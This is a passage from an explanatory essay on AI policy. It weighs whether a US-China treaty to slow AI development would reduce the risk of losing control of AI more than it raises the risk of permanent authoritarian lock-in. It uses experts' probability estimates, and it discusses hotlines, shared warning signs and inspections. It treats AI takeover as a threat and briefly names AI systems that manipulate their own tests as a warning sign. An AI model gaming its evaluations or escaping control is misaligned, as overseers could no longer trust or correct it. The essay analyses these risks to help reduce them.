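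Plan A still recommends a deal because it considers a race far more dangerous than this example assumes. Suppose a race had a 60% chance of ending in loss of control, a lasting treaty cut this to 20%, and a treaty that collapsed raised it to 75%. With the same lock-in risks as before, the treaty would need only about a 35% chance of holding to be better than no treaty.

The 5% chance of lock-in without a treaty may also be much too low. *AI 2040* repeats its authors' earlier prediction that the race will end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by nonplus (2026) for Forethought, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, if superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment. The estimate is partly guesswork and has a wide range. The two most likely routes are an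 autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. A treaty that let China catch up could make the first route more likely, while one that opened American companies to foreign inspectors could make the second harder to hide.

If a race had a 15% chance of ending in lock-in and the treaty reduced this to 12%, there would be no trade-off. Even the second treaty would be worth signing, mainly because it would reduce the risk of tyranny.

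| Illustrative case | Combined harm without a treaty | Combined harm with a treaty | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| First treaty: loss of control falls from 20% to 10%, lock-in rises from 5% to 12% | 25 | 22 | Treaty |
| Second treaty: loss of control falls from 5% to 3%, lock-in rises from 5% to 12% | 10 | 15 | No treaty |
| First treaty, with lock-in twice as bad | 30 | 34 | No treaty |
| First treaty, with a 52% chance of holding and a more dangerous race if it collapses | 25 | 27 | No treaty |
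| Second treaty, if the race has a 15% chance of lock-in | 20 | 15 | Treaty |

A dictator can use superintelligence to stay in power only if it obeys, so anything that makes alignment more likely to succeed also gives would-be dictators more chances. Suppose developers lose control 50% of the time in a race and 20% of the time under a treaty, and the 23% estimate applies whenever they keep control. The chance of lock-in would rise from 11.5% to 18.4%, even though the treaty gave no ruler new power. Some of that added risk would come from people surviving who would otherwise have died. The chance of either disaster would still fall from 61.5% to 38.4%.

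### How experts fill in the numbers

Sammy Martin takes the threat from authoritarian states seriously but still opposes racing. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares a global moratorium with two other main strategies. Under "strategic advantage", the United States or an alliance takes charge of AI development and tries to win. Under "cooperative development", governments regulate companies and encourage them to use AI for defence, such as by improving cybersecurity, before dangerous systems spread.

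Their preferred strategy depends on how hard alignment is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and on how soon AI could fully replace a human remote worker. They favour a moratorium if alignment is nearly impossible (level 8 or above) and such AI is less than about ten years away, because it would not matter who built it. They also favour one if such AI is extremely close, even when alignment is easier, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. Strategic advantage does better if alignment is fairly easy and such AI is less than five years away. If it is more than 20 years away, they would choose cooperative development however hard alignment is.

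These preferences depend on knowing how hard alignment is and how much time is left, and nobody knows either. When a reader objected, Martin agreed that adding realistic uncertainty to the model would probably strengthen the case for a moratorium, because misalignment would be so much worse than a successful moratorium. But he called a half-successful moratorium "the worst of all worlds" if alignment is feasible. Careful developers might slow down while reckless ones carried on, and someone could then build a misaligned system before the careful developers had built a defence against it.

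Martin and colleagues also consider how easily governments could change course. Governments could gradually tighten ordinary regulation until it became a moratorium, but they could hardly switch from a moratorium to a bid for dominance. A bid for dominance would destroy much of the trust they needed to cooperate later. This is a reason to start with regulation if there is time, and to think hard before committing to either of the other strategies.

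Scher and colleagues see much less of a trade-off. They think a race carries more authoritarian risk than their halt does, so the treaty would reduce both risks. They also think humanity could probably survive police states, wars and AI-designed biological weapons, and they consider an AI takeover less reversible. But people can survive a dictatorship without ever escaping it, and Scher and colleagues warn elsewhere about permanent authoritarian lock-in. They expect the comparison could change while a treaty was in force. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might have to weigh the danger that it would succeed against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

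*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, which he likens to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He also thinks loss of control is more likely than not in a race. If the two estimates cover the same kind of disaster, Plan A would reduce the risk by at least 35 percentage points, and only an enormous increase in the chance of tyranny would cancel that out. Still, he and his co-authors introduced *AI 2040* as only the "least bad plan we currently know of".

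Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. This estimate matters mainly to people deciding whether to campaign for it. Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, had earlier taken feasibility into account in this way in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under the most ambitious of five plans and 75% under the least ambitious, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort to prevent one. The plans differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't measure what a treaty alone would achieve. Although he estimated the lowest risk under the most ambitious plan, he recommended working mainly on the less ambitious ones, which rely heavily on staff and leaders at AI companies.

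Nora Belrose's estimates support the opposite conclusion from Kokotajlo's. She put the chance of an alignment catastrophe at 1% to 2%, so a treaty could reduce that risk by at most two percentage points, and a three-point rise in the chance of tyranny would outweigh the reduction. Tom Davidson thinks the comparison favours Plan A, although, writing for Forethought, he called a single global dictator "an absolute worst-case scenario" for the concentration of power.

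### Is extinction worse than tyranny?

The value of w depends heavily on how long a tyranny would last. The best reason to think extinction is worse is that people can recover from tyranny. Nazi rule in Germany lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union lasted 69. Rulers die, and their successors sometimes change course, as Deng Xiaoping did after Mao. People living under a dictatorship can also raise children, enjoy their friends' company and wait for something better.

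A worldwide tyranny with a 1% chance of ending each year would last about a century on average. That would be terrible, but it would take up only about 1% of a 10,000-year human future, while extinction would eliminate that future entirely.

The best reply is that AI could remove most of what ends dictatorships. AI systems don't grow old, and they could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes long after the ruler died. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could allow institutions to pursue fixed goals for millions of years. If AI reduced the yearly chance of the tyranny ending from 1% to 0.001%, the tyranny would last for about 95% of those 10,000 years on average.

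This is a strong reply to the claim that tyranny always ends, but whether a permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction depends on what life under it would be like. Martin and colleagues rank a permanent future with more suffering than flourishing alongside extinction, as something to prevent above all else. They give lower priority to preventing a permanent surveillance state run by an unaccountable elite if most people in it have lives worth living. In the first kind of future, w could be well above 1, and every additional century would make things worse. In the second it would be below 1, though perhaps not far below for someone who cares a great deal about freedom or about what humanity could otherwise have achieved.

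The number of people the tyranny would rule also matters. A treaty might entrench the Communist Party in China without giving anyone control of the rest of the world. The Party already governs China, which has about a sixth of the world's population, so the added harm would be the loss of those people's chance of a freer government. That would be a grave harm, but a much smaller one than a global dictatorship.

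A regional tyranny may also be easier to escape than a global one. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes struggle to last when people can compare them with freer countries, and that a world government could remove this weakness. If he is right, a treaty that leaves several independent powers in place is less dangerous than one that creates a single global authority. But a regional tyranny might not stay small. If superintelligence made it possible to settle other planets, a government with a guaranteed share of space could eventually rule far more people than are alive today.

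### Agreements that don't limit AI

The United States and China could also agree on something much smaller than a treaty, such as a hotline. A hotline would give governments no new powers over their citizens and no share in a superintelligence, so it would add very little to the risk of lock-in. It would be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of losing control of AI by only one percentage point, provided it didn't get in the way of a better agreement.

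The United States and China discussed a channel for reporting AI incidents in September, but it is still very limited. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes it as, for now, an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. Yang thinks the Cold War hotline is the wrong model for most AI risks. Nuclear weapons belong to a few states, stay in known places and have a clear chain of command, while AI models spread quickly across borders. By September, for example, Chinese models accounted for most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. An incident could start with a company or a hacker, and Bessent and He might not hear about it in time. The line could still be useful if it kept one government from mistaking the other's accident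 for an attack.

Shared warning signs would require more of both governments. Besides the rapid automation of AI research, Wagman suggests watching for AI systems that try to manipulate their own tests, unusual increases in computing, and practices that leave people less able to see what AI systems are doing. She doesn't expect the two countries to agree soon on censorship, surveillance or the values AI should serve, but thinks neither wants a catastrophe. An agreement limited to these signs would give Chinese negotiators little opportunity to add rules about political content. It would also be easier to negotiate before any signs appeared, because afterwards one government would be arguing about whether to stop its own best model.

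Governments can also get used to inspections before they accept limits. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, which was not a treaty, the Soviet Union and 34 other states agreed to let each other inspect large military exercises at short notice. The Soviet Union had resisted on-site inspections for decades, but American officers carried one out there in August 1987. That December the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which required much more demanding inspections. The first agreement may not have led to the second, because Mikhail Gorbachev's desire for better relations could explain both. Still, officials on each side had some experience of inspections by the time they had to plan hundreds of them. American and Chinese officials could get similar experience by visiting a few data centres that contain nothing secret.

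### False security and lost time

Small agreements can do harm if people mistake them for larger ones. A president who has set up a dialogue can tell worried voters that the government is dealing with the problem, and some of them will stop pressing for more. An agreement can also reassure one side more than it should, as the Biological Weapons Convention did when the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its bioweapons programme.

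Lost time could do even more harm. *AI 2040* predicts that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. Two years of fruitless talks could therefore use up anywhere from a fifth of that time to all of it.

Delay could also make a treaty more oppressive. Until someone trains a dangerous model, governments can concentrate on controlling training. Scher and colleagues point out that once such a model exists, governments will also have to control who runs it, which requires much more invasive monitoring. By then, chips will have spread further, and governments may have built large secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues thought probably did not exist in late 2025. A treaty signed a few years from now might therefore be less likely to prevent loss of control than the same treaty signed today, and more likely to lead to lock-in.

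Officials can set up a hotline while they negotiate other things, so these drawbacks are a poor reason to refuse one. They are a better reason not to spend years on a weak treaty, especially one that would slow only the most careful developers.

Governments could also use a small agreement to prepare for a larger one. Martin and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a moratorium that would take effect only when a specified event occurs. The trigger might be an AI system that can fully replace human scientists, or the first time a misaligned system deliberately causes someone's death. Leaders may find this easier to accept than an immediate halt because they would give up nothing until the danger was more obvious. But a system that can replace scientists could already be improving itself by the time anyone confirmed its abilities. The government whose company had built it would also have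 the most to gain by denying that the trigger had been met.
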